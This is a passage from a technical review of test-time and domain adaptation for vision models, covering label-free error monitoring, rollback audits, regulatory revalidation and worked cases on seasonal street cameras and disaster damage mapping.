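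Agreement between models, which can be measured without labels, offers another way to estimate target accuracy. Across many networks, target accuracy plotted against source accuracy on a suitable scale tends to follow a straight line, and agreement between pairs of networks often follows nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source images and 60% of target images, and another pair on 80% and 40%. On an ordinary scale, the line through these points implies that a network with 85% source accuracy has about 50% target accuracy. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that adaptation strengthens both relationships, which should make this estimate more useful for adapted models than for frozen ones.

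The operator has to run several networks to get such a line, and networks that make the same mistakes will agree even when they are wrong. Disagreement can also mislead, at least between sensors. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that an accelerometer and a skin-temperature sensor measure different physical processes, so a difference between them does not mean either is faulty.

### Raising an alarm when errors exceed a limit

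Operators may not need an exact estimate if they can learn when the error rate has become unacceptable. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues designed flags predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In slightly simplified form, the error rate is

$$\text{error} = F - A + M$$

where $F$ is the share of predictions that the monitor flags, $A$ the share that it flags although they are right, and $M$ the share that it leaves unflagged although they are wrong. Only $F$ is known without labels. The monitor assumes that, averaged over the stream, $A$ is no larger than its value on source images, $A_0$, plus $M$. It then follows that

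$$\text{error} \ge F - A_0$$

If the monitor flags 30% of the new predictions, and 8% of the predictions on source images were flagged but correct, the error rate on the new images is at least 22%. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the source error by more than a set tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues mostly used a tolerance of 5 percentage points and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%. This limit covers the whole stream, so the operator can check the monitor as often as they like.

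In their experiments, the alarm went off within 25 batches when they adapted a vision transformer to severely noisy images. It stayed silent on unshifted photographs and on later satellite images, where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected collapse, going off shortly after an excessive learning rate drove Tent to predict a single class. This was probably because the collapsed model was also wrong on the labelled source images, so the recomputed threshold flagged nearly everything.

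The monitor can fail in two ways. If mild fog makes the model unsure of predictions that are still right, $A$ rises and the monitor may raise a false alarm. If the model is confidently wrong, $M$ rises while $F$ stays low, so the lower limit on the error is correct but too low to be useful. Heavy cloud made the model confidently wrong in tests by Lehmann and colleagues, so the monitor would probably have raised no alarm. For T3A and similar methods, Schirmer and colleagues had to replace uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class reference point, because uncertainty no longer separated right predictions from wrong ones. Checking the assumption requires target labels.

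The monitor also tracks the average error since it started, so a long period of low error can hide a recent failure. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 60%. Even if the errors were measured perfectly, the average would take about 1,111 more batches to pass 15%. Restarting the monitor every day would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The guarantee also assumes that the data are independent, and consecutive video frames are not.

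### Small labelled audits and a procedure for rolling back

A frozen copy of the model provides a simpler safeguard. Let $\phi$ be the share of images on which the frozen and adapted models give different answers. Their accuracies can differ only because of these images, so

$$\left|\text{acc}_{\text{adapted}} - \text{acc}_{\text{frozen}}\right| \le \phi$$

If the adapted and frozen models disagree on 3% of a set of images, adaptation has lowered accuracy on that set by at most 3 percentage points, whatever the correct labels are. This limit holds for any shift, but both models may be performing badly. Running the frozen ResNet-50 on one batch in ten would add about 4 milliseconds per batch on the RTX 4080.

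A large $\phi$ does not prove harm, because a useful update also changes predictions. To find out whether the update helped, a person should label images on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 10% of images, labelling 100 randomly chosen disagreements gives the difference in accuracy to within about 2 points, while a random sample of all images would need about 1,000 labels for the same precision. At six seconds per label, the audit takes 10 minutes instead of 100.

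Auditing the images on which two models disagree shows which model is better, but finding out whether either is good enough requires a random sample. Labels meant to improve the model require a different selection of images again. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) selects images that would change the model in an unusual direction if it trained on them. A person labels these images or marks them as belonging to no known class. On noisy versions of small photographs, the resulting classifier was 5.8% more accurate than the best earlier method. The share of images from unknown classes that its detector wrongly accepted as familiar fell by 15.2%.

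An operator could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. Keep the frozen model and its original normalisation statistics, and save every adapted version that passes an audit.
2. Before deployment, replay a long labelled stream from similar conditions. Record disagreement and prediction concentration while adaptation helps and after it starts to do harm, and set the limits between the two.
3. In use, run the frozen model on a sample of batches and calculate both measures.
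4. If either passes its limit, stop learning and return to the last version that passed an audit, or to the frozen model if there is none.
5. Label a random sample of the disagreements, and resume adaptation only if the adapted model does better on them.
6. If a random sample of all images shows that both models are poor, abstain and pass the images to a person.

A city can follow all six steps, but a drone without a connection can do only the third and fourth during a flight. On severely corrupted images, ETA can be right more than twice as often as the frozen model, so rolling back after a false alarm could discard a much better map. It would be safer for the drone to store both sets of predictions and let the team compare them after landing.

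### Revalidating a model that keeps changing

An organisation that validates its software before use has to decide when an adapted model counts as a new one. Under Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a system classed as high-risk must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had determined it by the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Self-training carries a closely related risk, because the model learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

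The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in road traffic management and systems that prioritize the dispatch of emergency services, so both a city and a disaster team could fall under it. The duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as these two, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

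The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the FDA published its final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, but it has to state the performance that an updated device must achieve.

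Offline retraining fits both systems fairly well, because engineers can test each new version against criteria set in advance. AdaBN and MEMO might fit too. They carry nothing over from one batch or image to the next, so engineers can test the whole procedure as if it were a fixed model. Tent is much harder to validate, because its parameters depend on every image it has received since the last reset. A provider could make validation easier by specifying in advance which parameters may change, how far they may move and when the system must reset them, and then testing the model on long streams within those limits.

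## A worked case: adapting to the seasons

Seasonal change is one of the easier shifts to plan for. It is predictable, and a city probably has images from last winter. It also recurs, so a version of the model that works this winter may work again next winter. Much of the change is gradual, as the sun gets lower and the trees lose their leaves over several weeks.

Because the city knows when winter is coming, engineers have months to retrain the model offline, tune it and check the result. The seasons change gradually, so they can adapt the model in small steps. Since the seasons also recur, it is worth storing a version of the model for each one, and methods that overwrite what the model learned in summer are less suitable. Within a season, however, snow can cover a street overnight and melt two days later, so a city may also want a method that responds within minutes.

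### What a season changes

Some seasonal changes affect only appearance, such as when low sun casts long shadows or bare trees reveal the buildings behind them. Others affect what is in the scene, such as the holiday traffic in Dymond's smart-city example.

Seasons cause both kinds of change in pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. Snow changes the background, and hibernating or migrating species disappear from the pictures. For satellite images of farmland, the kind of change depends on the label. A field that is green in May and bare in November is still "cropland", but if the label is the crop now growing there, the correct label changes too.

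Methods that align features or recompute normalisation statistics can force errors when class proportions change between seasons. Engineers can instead use earlier years' records to adjust the model's predictions without retraining it. If bears appear in 8% of a reserve's labelled summer photographs but only 0.5% of its January ones, engineers can give "bear" a sixteenth of its usual weight in January. This assumes that the bears' seasonal timing stays the same from year to year.

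*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark that WILDS 2.0 later extended, includes 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, 523,846 satellite images labelled by land use and 6,515 images of wheat fields. It tests models on photographs from new cameras, satellite images from later years, and images of wheat from other places and times. None of these tests isolates the season, so the mostly poor results that adaptation achieves on them are weak evidence about a shift from autumn to winter at one site. Driving datasets are more informative, although they sort images by weather and light instead of by date.

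### Retraining for bad weather

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) introduced a dataset of 4,006 street scenes from Switzerland with nearly every pixel labelled, including about a thousand scenes each for fog, night, rain and snow. The paper tested eight UDA methods on a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, which shows streets in clear daytime weather. Without adaptation, the model's mIoU on ACDC was 38.0. Only two methods improved on that. The better one, FDA, transforms source images to look more like target images, and reached 45.7. Training on just 100 labelled ACDC scenes gave 47.1, and training on all 1,600 in the training set gave 55.3.

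Snow was especially difficult. When Sakaridis and colleagues adapted the model to snow alone, FDA raised mIoU from 40.2 to 46.9, but the other six methods they tried all lowered it. Snow makes roads and pavements look alike, and even a model trained on labelled snowy scenes did worse on these two classes than similar models did in the other conditions.

Unlike a moving car, a fixed street camera records the same view all year, so a summer image can show where the pavement lies under the snow. ACDC pairs each scene with a clear-weather image, and MGCDA, a method that uses such pairs, raised mIoU from 43.7 to 48.7. MGCDA scored higher than FDA, but it started from a better model and gained less, so the value of the pairs is still unclear.

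ACDC probably makes winter look harsher than it usually is, because Sakaridis and colleagues kept only footage in which the bad weather was intense. But it probably also understates some of the difficulty, since each recording has only one adverse condition and a January evening can be both snowy and dark.

### Updating the model as the weather changes

Researchers also use ACDC to test continual adaptation, in which a model goes through fog, night, rain and snow without a reset and then repeats the cycle. *Orthogonal Projection Subspace to Aggregate Online Prior-knowledge for Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2025) describes the repetition as a way to simulate real-world change. The table gives the mIoU that *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports over ten rounds for SegFormer-B5, a segmentation transformer trained on Cityscapes. SVDP is designed for segmentation.

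| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 68.5 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Tent | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| SVDP | 72.8 | 44.2 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 60.9 |

The two methods that need the least compute make the model worse, which the survey attributes to the network using layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. AdaBN is therefore a good first choice for a city that runs a ResNet-50, but not for one that runs this transformer. Hybrid-TTA has the highest score in the survey, 62.2, and runs about 20 times faster than comparable methods.

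Tent declines slowly enough that a short trial could miss it. In *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent matched the frozen model's 56.7 in the first round, then fell to 55.9 and 55.0. More recent methods maintain their scores better. *TestDG* (2025) reports 62.0, 62.6 and 62.3 over three rounds, and *Dance Across Shifts* (2026), whose method also uses a few labelled synthetic scenes, reports 61.7, 61.8 and 62.1.

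These gains of 5 or 6 points are useful, but a "round" is a poor substitute for a year. Ten passes through all of ACDC is about 40,000 images, which a camera records in 28 minutes at 24 frames per second. In a longer test on synthetic corruptions, *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports that SVDP lost 5% mIoU in fog by the end.

The most detailed evidence on speed is older and partly simulated. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Botet Colomer, Dovesi and colleagues (2023) added synthetic rain to Cityscapes, increasing it from none to a 200-millimetre storm and then reducing it again. Their method, HAMLET, keeps some labelled source images for training and updates the model only when a detector registers a change in conditions. They ran a small SegFormer on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU.

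| Method | Frames per second | mIoU in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 48.4 | 31.2 |
| Larger frozen model | 11.5 | 46.7 |
| Tent | 10.0 | 35.9 |
| CoTTA | 0.6 | 57.2 |
| CoTTA, updating every 50th frame | 27.0 | 39.7 |
| HAMLET | 29.1 | 59.2 |

HAMLET nearly doubles the frozen model's score in the heaviest rain and still processes 29 frames per second. That is 40% slower than the frozen model, although the paper's text gives the slowdown as 25%. Most of the speed comes from updating the model only after a detector finds a change in the weather. In a separate comparison, this raised the rate from 7.0 to 29.5 frames per second but cut mIoU in the heaviest rain from 60.2 to 51.8. Adjusting the learning rate and the mix of training images to the size of the change recovered most of that loss. In a storm that changed three times as often, the full method ran at only 9.1 frames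 per second. HAMLET therefore suits a city with long spells of steady weather better than one with frequent showers.

Tests in gradually changing weather rely heavily on simulation. *The Golden Subspace* (2026), for example, reports that a method called GOLD performed about as well as CoTTA in simulated driving scenes with less computation. None of these tests uses footage from a fixed camera over a whole year.

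### Adapting in small steps

If the shift from summer to winter is too large for self-training, engineers can retrain the model on September's images, then October's, and so on. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed this procedure. At each step $t$, the previous model supplies pseudo-labels $\hat y_{t-1}$ for the new unlabelled images $S_t$, and a new model trains on them:

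$$\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{x \in S_t} \ell\left(f_\theta(x),\, \hat y_{t-1}(x)\right)$$

Suppose a model tells cars from buses by a single number. In summer, cars have the value −1 and buses 1, and the model puts its boundary at 0. By winter both values have risen by 3, to 2 and 4. The summer model labels every winter vehicle a bus, so training on its pseudo-labels cannot help. But if the values rise by 0.5 a week, cars are at −0.5 and buses at 1.5 after the first week. The old boundary still separates them, and retraining on the pseudo-labels moves it to the new midpoint, 0.5. After six weeks of this, the boundary is at 3 and the model has made no mistakes. If the values ever rose by more than 1 in a week, the model would label every car a bus, and retraining on those labels could not correct it.

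The new model has to move its boundary to the middle of the gap, even though the old boundary already agrees with all the pseudo-labels. Kumar and colleagues show that this requires regularisation, no matter how many images there are. Regularisation restricts the model in a way that favours boundaries far from the data.

The procedure was tested on classifying students' gender from American high-school portraits. The labelled source images dated from 1905 to 1935 and the target images from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between. The source model classified 75% of the target images correctly. Self-training raised this to 77% when applied directly to the target images, 79% when applied to all the unlabelled images at once, and 84% when applied to them in chronological order.

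The guarantee behind the method depends on several assumptions. At every step, some linear classifier must separate the classes well, the class proportions must stay the same, and no example may move further than the margin, the distance that the model tries to keep between its boundary and the data. If $r$ is the largest movement as a fraction of the margin and $\alpha_0$ is the initial loss, the loss after $T$ steps is at most

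$$\left(\frac{2}{1-r}\right)^{T+1}\left(\alpha_0 + \text{sampling error}\right)$$

With $r = 0.2$ and no sampling error, an initial loss of 0.001 could grow to 0.04 after three steps and 0.61 after six. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) improves the analysis of the same algorithm, and Koebler and colleagues note that bounds in later work grow only linearly with the number of steps. Each step can still add errors, so weekly retraining through a stable July would bring risk without much benefit.

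Gradual self-training also depends on the images themselves changing in small steps. When Kumar and colleagues rotated handwritten digits a little further at each step, it reached 88% accuracy, compared with 33% for adapting in a single jump. They then kept the digits either nearly upright or rotated by about 55 degrees, and gradually increased the share of rotated ones. Accuracy reached only 34%, because there were no digits at intermediate angles. The lengthening shadows of autumn resemble the first case. Snow resembles the second, since December brings more snowy days than November, but each street goes from clear to white in a few hours. Engineers could try sorting last winter's images by depth of snow instead of by date, if there were enough light snowfalls to supply the intermediate images.

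*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a simulated driving dataset, gives mixed evidence for adapting in small steps. It varies cloud, rain, fog, time of day and the number of vehicles and pedestrians, but does not include snow. The researchers took a segmentation model trained in clear daylight and compared adapting it in a single jump with adapting it in small steps, using adversarial alignment instead of self-training.

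| Change from clear daytime | No adaptation | One jump | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To night | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| To rain | 54.6 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| To fog | 62.4 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

Small steps increased the gain in mIoU at night and in rain, but also the harm in fog. They cannot fix a method that makes the model worse, so engineers should compare each version with the frozen model before adapting it further.

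### When a season returns

A model that has adapted to winter may perform worse the next summer than the city's original model. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sun and colleagues ran Tent on simulated sequences that went from clear daytime to night, fog or rain and back again. Accuracy improved in the new conditions, but the model did not recover its original accuracy in clear daytime. The learning rate that worked best for the new conditions also caused the most forgetting. Slower changes needed lower learning rates, and the longest sequence lasted only 33 minutes, so a real season might need a very low one. HAMLET also forgot a little. Its mIoU in clear weather fell from 73.4 before a synthetic storm to 71.0 after it. Tent's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.8 in the same test, but Tent had adapted much less to the heaviest rain.

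Methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged cannot make it forget what it has learned. *TestMate* (Fotiou, Mygdalis and Pitas, 2026) uses a second, small network to divide each image into regions, then shifts the model's predictions for uncertain pixels towards the most common label in their region. This raised mIoU from 36.7 to 39.6 on real streets for a model trained on video-game scenes, but the test involved no change of season. The method would probably help less with snow, because if the model labels most of a snow-covered pavement as road, the most common label in that region is wrong.

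Alternatively, a city can store one set of parameters per season. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tests this with one set for the Cityscapes dataset and another for all of ACDC. Autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct images, select the set to use for each image. They selected the correct set every time, so the system lost no accuracy on the dataset it learned first. However, the two datasets also come from different cameras and places, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than autumn and winter images from one camera.

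Storage is rarely an obstacle. Four complete copies of a ResNet-50 take about 410 megabytes, and four sets of normalisation parameters and statistics take less than 2. Choosing the right set is harder, since going by the date would select the spring version on a snowy day in April. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate model on labelled images for each condition and then tested it on the others, which shows how much a wrong choice might lower performance. The snow model scored modestly below the rain model on rainy scenes (69.3 against 73.5) but far below the night model at night (38.0 against 59.2). A city that stores several versions should therefore probably separate day from night before it separates the seasons.

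### A yearly budget

Suppose a city has one GPU that spends the whole year, 8,760 hours, on prediction. Continuous updating with a method such as ETA takes about 2.45 times as long as prediction alone, so it adds

$$8{,}760 \times (2.45 - 1) \approx 12{,}700$$

Adaptation would take about 12,720 extra GPU-hours a year. The first GPU has no spare time, so the city would need two more. Retraining the model offline four times a year uses less GPU time if each retraining takes less than a quarter of that, or about 3,180 GPU-hours.

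Actual compute use is probably far lower. A typical retraining run takes about 24 GPU-hours, so trying ten settings takes 240 GPU-hours per season, or 960 per year. The limit is about thirteen times higher, although the figures come from different GPUs and are not strictly comparable. Even ten settings of a method that occupies four GPUs for three days would take 2,880 GPU-hours per season, still just under the limit.

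The cost of continuous updating falls in proportion to the load, because a GPU that processes fewer images also has fewer to learn from.

| Share of the year spent on prediction | Extra GPU-hours for continuous updating | Break-even for each seasonal retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12,700 | 3,180 |
| 50% | 6,350 | 1,590 |
| 25% | 3,180 | 790 |
| 10% | 1,270 | 320 |
| 5% | 640 | 160 |

Continuous updating therefore takes less GPU time than four 240-hour retrainings only at loads below about 8%. Learning from one batch in ten takes 1,270 hours at full load, but at half load it takes about 640, which is less than the 960 hours for retraining. Below a load of about 41%, full updating also fits into time when the GPU would otherwise be idle, so the city pays only for electricity, although offline retraining can use idle time too.

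The number of models matters as much as the load. One busy GPU can serve 53 cameras, and if they all share a model, retraining takes 960 hours however many cameras the city adds. If every camera needed its own tuned model, retraining would take about 51,000 hours, and continuous updating would use much less compute. Retraining has an advantage when the seasons repeat, because the city can reuse this year's winter version next year after a check, while continuous updating uses the same amount of compute every year.

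Continuous updating can still be worth a higher price if the weather changes within hours, if an unforeseen condition such as smoke reaches the city, or if privacy rules forbid storing images for retraining. Running the updates on separate hardware avoids delays. *FogTTA* (2026), a method for detecting objects in fog, is designed so that its updates do not hold up predictions. AdaBN also responds quickly and uses less computing time, adding roughly 540 hours a year for a ResNet-50 at full load.

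### Labelling every season once

The city could instead label images from all four seasons and train a single model on them. That model would need no updates, stored versions or extra computation per prediction. In the ACDC tests, the segmentation network HRNet scored 35.3 after training on Cityscapes alone and 75.0 after training on labelled scenes from all four conditions. Training on both collections gave 74.8 on ACDC and 81.2 on Cityscapes, where the model trained on Cityscapes alone scored 80.4, so adding bad-weather scenes did not reduce accuracy in good weather.

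A single model for all conditions also did better than four HRNets each trained and used on only one condition, which together scored 70.9. Each of the four had only a quarter of the labelled images, which may explain much of the difference. With another network, DeepLabv3+, the single model led by only 0.4 points overall and was 0.9 points worse on snow.

Labelling time depends on the kind of label. At six seconds per whole-image label, one person can label 1,000 images for each of the four seasons in under seven hours total, which makes a year of continuous updating hard to justify for a simple classifier. Labelling every pixel of an ACDC scene took 3.3 hours, so at that rate 100 scenes would take 330 hours and 1,600 would take 5,280.

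If a GPU-hour costs $1 and an hour of labelling costs $20, labelling the 100 scenes costs $6,600, which would pay for about half a year of continuous updating at full load or nearly seven years of seasonal retraining. Labelling the 1,600 scenes costs about $106,000, enough for more than eight years of continuous updating. A city that needs pixel labels could start with the public ones from ACDC and add a small sample from its own cameras. Collecting images from every season would take at least a year, and if that winter were mild, the sample might contain no snow.

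## A worked case: damage assessment after a disaster

Unlike a change of season, a disaster comes suddenly and may never happen in the same place again, and nobody has labelled images of it beforehand. *HASTE* (2026), which describes a platform for mapping damaged buildings, notes that humanitarian organisations decide in the first hours where to send search-and-rescue teams, how much shelter to prepare and how to route aid. A more accurate map may be of little use if it arrives after those decisions.

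### A drone-based model at two hurricanes

Three years after Dymond described a hypothetical disaster drone, a team tried something similar in practice. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report the first known operational use of machine learning to assess building damage from drone images. The state of Florida used their system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in August and September 2024.

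Software first stitches the drone's photographs into one map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The team then overlays building outlines from a public dataset. A segmentation network gives each pixel scores for five damage classes, and the system adds up the scores under each outline to choose one label for the building. The network had been trained for 36 hours on 17,624 labelled buildings from six earlier disasters. The process had no adaptation step, so the network's weights stayed fixed when it was applied to new storms.

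The system assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing, and people inspected every output before emergency managers received it. Nobody measured its accuracy at the hurricanes. On four other disasters that the network had not seen in training, its macro F1 score was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The F1 score for one class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the model's "destroyed" labels that are right, and the recall $R$ is the share of destroyed buildings that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the classes.

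Moving the images took far longer than processing them. A companion paper, *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), reports that about a day passed between hearing that a flight had collected data and being able to run the model. The field teams relied on satellite internet and a mobile network for emergency services, and other traffic had priority. In one case, someone carried the map to the emergency managers by hand, and the model could not run until the field teams had left.

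To speed up one transfer, the field team shrank its map of Dekle Beach to 15 megabytes. Each pixel then covered a patch of ground 25.3 centimetres wide, about twice the width in the coarsest training images. It covered about 235 times the area of a pixel at another site, where each was 1.65 centimetres wide. The researchers judged the model's labels for Dekle Beach invalid and withheld them. The total of 415 buildings appears to include those at Dekle Beach, because the amount of Helene imagery behind that total matches the two maps combined.

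### Faults that an update cannot repair

After the field teams had left, the researchers obtained the full-resolution images of Dekle Beach and ran the model again. The labels changed for 82.6% of the buildings. Correcting the positions of the building outlines changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages match 38 and 18 out of 46, the number of buildings whose outlines the researchers corrected, so both probably come from that very small sample.

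Disagreement is not the same as error, because the researchers had no correct labels to compare with. It does set a minimum on the errors, however. Wherever two labels for a building differ, at least one is wrong, so

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge \phi$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates and $\phi$ is the share of buildings with different labels. With $\phi = 0.826$, at least one set of labels was wrong for 41% of the buildings or more. The formula cannot identify which set that was, and both could have been poor.

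The deployment paper later describes the 39.1% as a loss of performance, but the measurement does not support that. Where Manzini and colleagues had correct labels, misplaced outlines reduced macro F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly modest effect for roads, with the best model's overlap with the correct labels falling from 0.331 to 0.312 when road lines kept their original positions. The effect at a particular site could still be much greater than these averages.

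Adapting the model would not fix a misplaced building outline. Even if the network labels every pixel correctly, the system would take the house's label from the lawn next to it. Self-training could make this worse by training the network to label lawns as undamaged buildings. The outlines have to be moved first, and at Dekle Beach the researchers made 13 adjustments by hand.

Adaptation might help with an unfamiliar resolution if the damage is still visible, although training on images at many scales seems more direct. Adaptation cannot restore detail that shrinking the image has removed. Instead of shrinking the map, the field team could send only the parts that contain buildings. At 2 centimetres per pixel, a square 20 metres wide contains a million pixels. If compression reduces each pixel from three bytes to 0.3, 46 such squares take about 14 megabytes, slightly less than the shrunken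 map. The team would need reasonably accurate building outlines, or larger squares to allow for errors.

Buildings and damage still look different from those in earlier disasters, which is the problem domain adaptation is meant to solve. The Florida papers did not test adaptation, so the evidence comes from satellite images and may not carry over to drones. Satellite pixels typically cover 30 to 50 centimetres, and Manzini and colleagues warn that labels made from satellite images also differ substantially from those made from drone images.

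### Transfer to an unseen disaster

Wang and colleagues, whose work on building damage concerns satellite images, describe the images from a disaster as a mixture of damaged and undamaged buildings:

$$P(x) = \pi P^d(x) + (1-\pi)P^n(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of damaged buildings, and $P^d$ and $P^n$ describe what damaged and undamaged buildings look like. A damage-proportion shift changes $\pi$, while a damage-appearance shift changes $P^d$ or $P^n$. For example, the training images might show roofs torn off by storms, and the new ones houses that burned down.

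Damage rates can differ widely even between fires in the same county at the same time. In the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the Eaton Fire damaged 14.3% of the buildings in its study area, compared with 65.0% for the Palisades Fire. If a model's features were perfectly aligned across these two areas, its error rates on them would add up to at least 50.7 percentage points.

*BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for testing transfer between disasters. It covers 384,596 buildings in 14 disasters, including earthquakes, floods, wildfires and explosions. Each example pairs an ordinary satellite image from before the disaster with a radar image from afterwards, because radar works at night and through cloud and smoke. A model must find the buildings and label each one as intact, damaged or destroyed.

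In the zero-shot test, the model trains on 13 disasters and is tested on the fourteenth without any labels from it for training. The one-shot test adds two labelled image pairs from the new disaster, one for training and one for choosing which saved version of the model to use. Together, the two pairs contain about 180 buildings on average. The table shows mIoU averaged over disasters for an older network and for the best of the seven that Chen and colleagues tested.

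| Labels from the disaster under test | DeepLabV3+ | ChangeMamba |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 35.6 | 39.4 |
| Two image pairs (one-shot) | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| 70% of the images for training, 10% for validation | 47.7 | 51.4 |

The gain from two labelled pairs varied widely around the average. For ChangeMamba, it was less than 2 points in eight of the 14 disasters but almost 15 points in one. A team could therefore label two pairs and see little improvement.

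Unsupervised adaptation helped less. FDA, which had also helped on snowy streets, was the best of five methods applied to DeepLabV3+, but it raised the zero-shot score only from 35.6 to 36.3. PyCDA, which relies on pseudo-labels, lowered it to 33.2. Combining the labelled pairs with unlabelled images worked somewhat better. Mean Teacher, a student-teacher method, raised the one-shot score from 38.8 to 40.0, although another method lowered it to 37.1.

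Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the difficulty. Destroyed buildings reflect radar differently from one disaster to the next, even between disasters of the same type, such as two earthquakes. The team also cannot tell which saved version of a model is best for a new disaster. Versions that did well on labelled images from old disasters often performed well below the best available version on the new one, and the labelled pairs only partly closed this gap.

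Another approach skips training on earlier disasters and looks for changes between the two images. Six such methods achieved F1 scores between 10.8% and 15.8%, compared with 7.8% for random guessing. They have trouble separating damage from ordinary changes such as plant growth.

### Adapting with a few damaged buildings

PANDA, the method Wang and colleagues propose, adds a small amount of human help. A person marks some damaged buildings in the new images and leaves all other buildings unlabelled. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning because the unlabelled group contains both damaged and undamaged buildings.

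PANDA starts with a network trained on earlier disasters. Like SHOT, it keeps the final classifier fixed and changes the features. One part of the method brings together the features of buildings that the classifier currently puts in the same class. If $s$ is the similarity of two buildings' features, the loss for the pair is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = 2\sqrt{1-s}$$

Some pairs are wrong, and the square root reduces the harm that unlikely pairs do. With the more usual loss of $2(1-s)$, a pair with a similarity of 0.1 has about 2.3 times as much influence on the features as a pair with a similarity of 0.9. With the square root, it has about three quarters as much.

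The second part, an extra classifier called the verifier, supplies the pseudo-labels. It learns from the marked buildings and from a running record of which class each unlabelled building has most resembled. If the verifier classifies a building as undamaged with high confidence, that prediction overrides the record for one step but does not erase it, so the method can correct an early mistake. The main network learns only from marked buildings and those the verifier classifies with high confidence. PANDA does not require the proportion of damaged buildings as an input.

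Wang and colleagues tested it on xBD, a set of satellite images from 19 disasters with 850,736 buildings. They used three disasters as targets: a tornado in Joplin, a volcanic eruption in Lower Puna and a wildfire in Santa Rosa. They left out the two other tornadoes and trained on the remaining 14 disasters, so the Joplin tornado was a new type of disaster for the model. They used 80% of each target's images for adaptation and 20% for testing. The table gives F1 scores for damaged buildings.

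| Method | Labels from the new disaster | Tornado | Volcano | Wildfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | None | 38.6 | 30.4 | 41.3 |
| TPDS | None | 43.0 | 75.9 | 24.3 |
| DCPL | None | 88.2 | 67.2 | 85.4 |
| Pretrained model with ImbPU | 400 damaged buildings | 86.1 | 50.7 | 52.9 |
| PANDA | 400 damaged buildings | 91.7 | 82.6 | 91.1 |

TPDS and DCPL are source-free methods. DCPL more than doubled the frozen model's score on every disaster without new labels, a far more encouraging result than those on BRIGHT. But the tasks differ considerably. In xBD, the model received ordinary photographs of buildings whose positions were already known, and only had to separate damaged buildings from undamaged ones. Source-free methods also carry a risk, since TPDS was the best label-free method on the volcano but made the model worse on the wildfire.

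Labels alone did not guarantee an improvement either. ImbPU, an existing positive-unlabelled method, started from the same pretrained model and used the same 400 labels as PANDA, but did worse than DCPL on all three disasters. PANDA's advantage therefore depends on how it uses the labels, as well as on having them.

The known positions also matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reference outlines with software-drawn ones, PANDA's score fell to 61.0 on the volcano but stayed above 92 on the other two disasters. Large pretrained models still needed adaptation. RemoteCLIP, which learned from satellite and aerial images paired with text, transferred poorly after training on the earlier disasters and worked best combined with PANDA.

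The Los Angeles wildfires are a stricter test, because the researchers had tested different settings on the tornado and the volcano but kept the same settings for the fires. They used 50 labelled damaged buildings and 2,000 unlabelled buildings for each fire.

| Method | Labels from the new fire | Eaton | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | None | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| DCPL | None | 62.5 | 71.8 |
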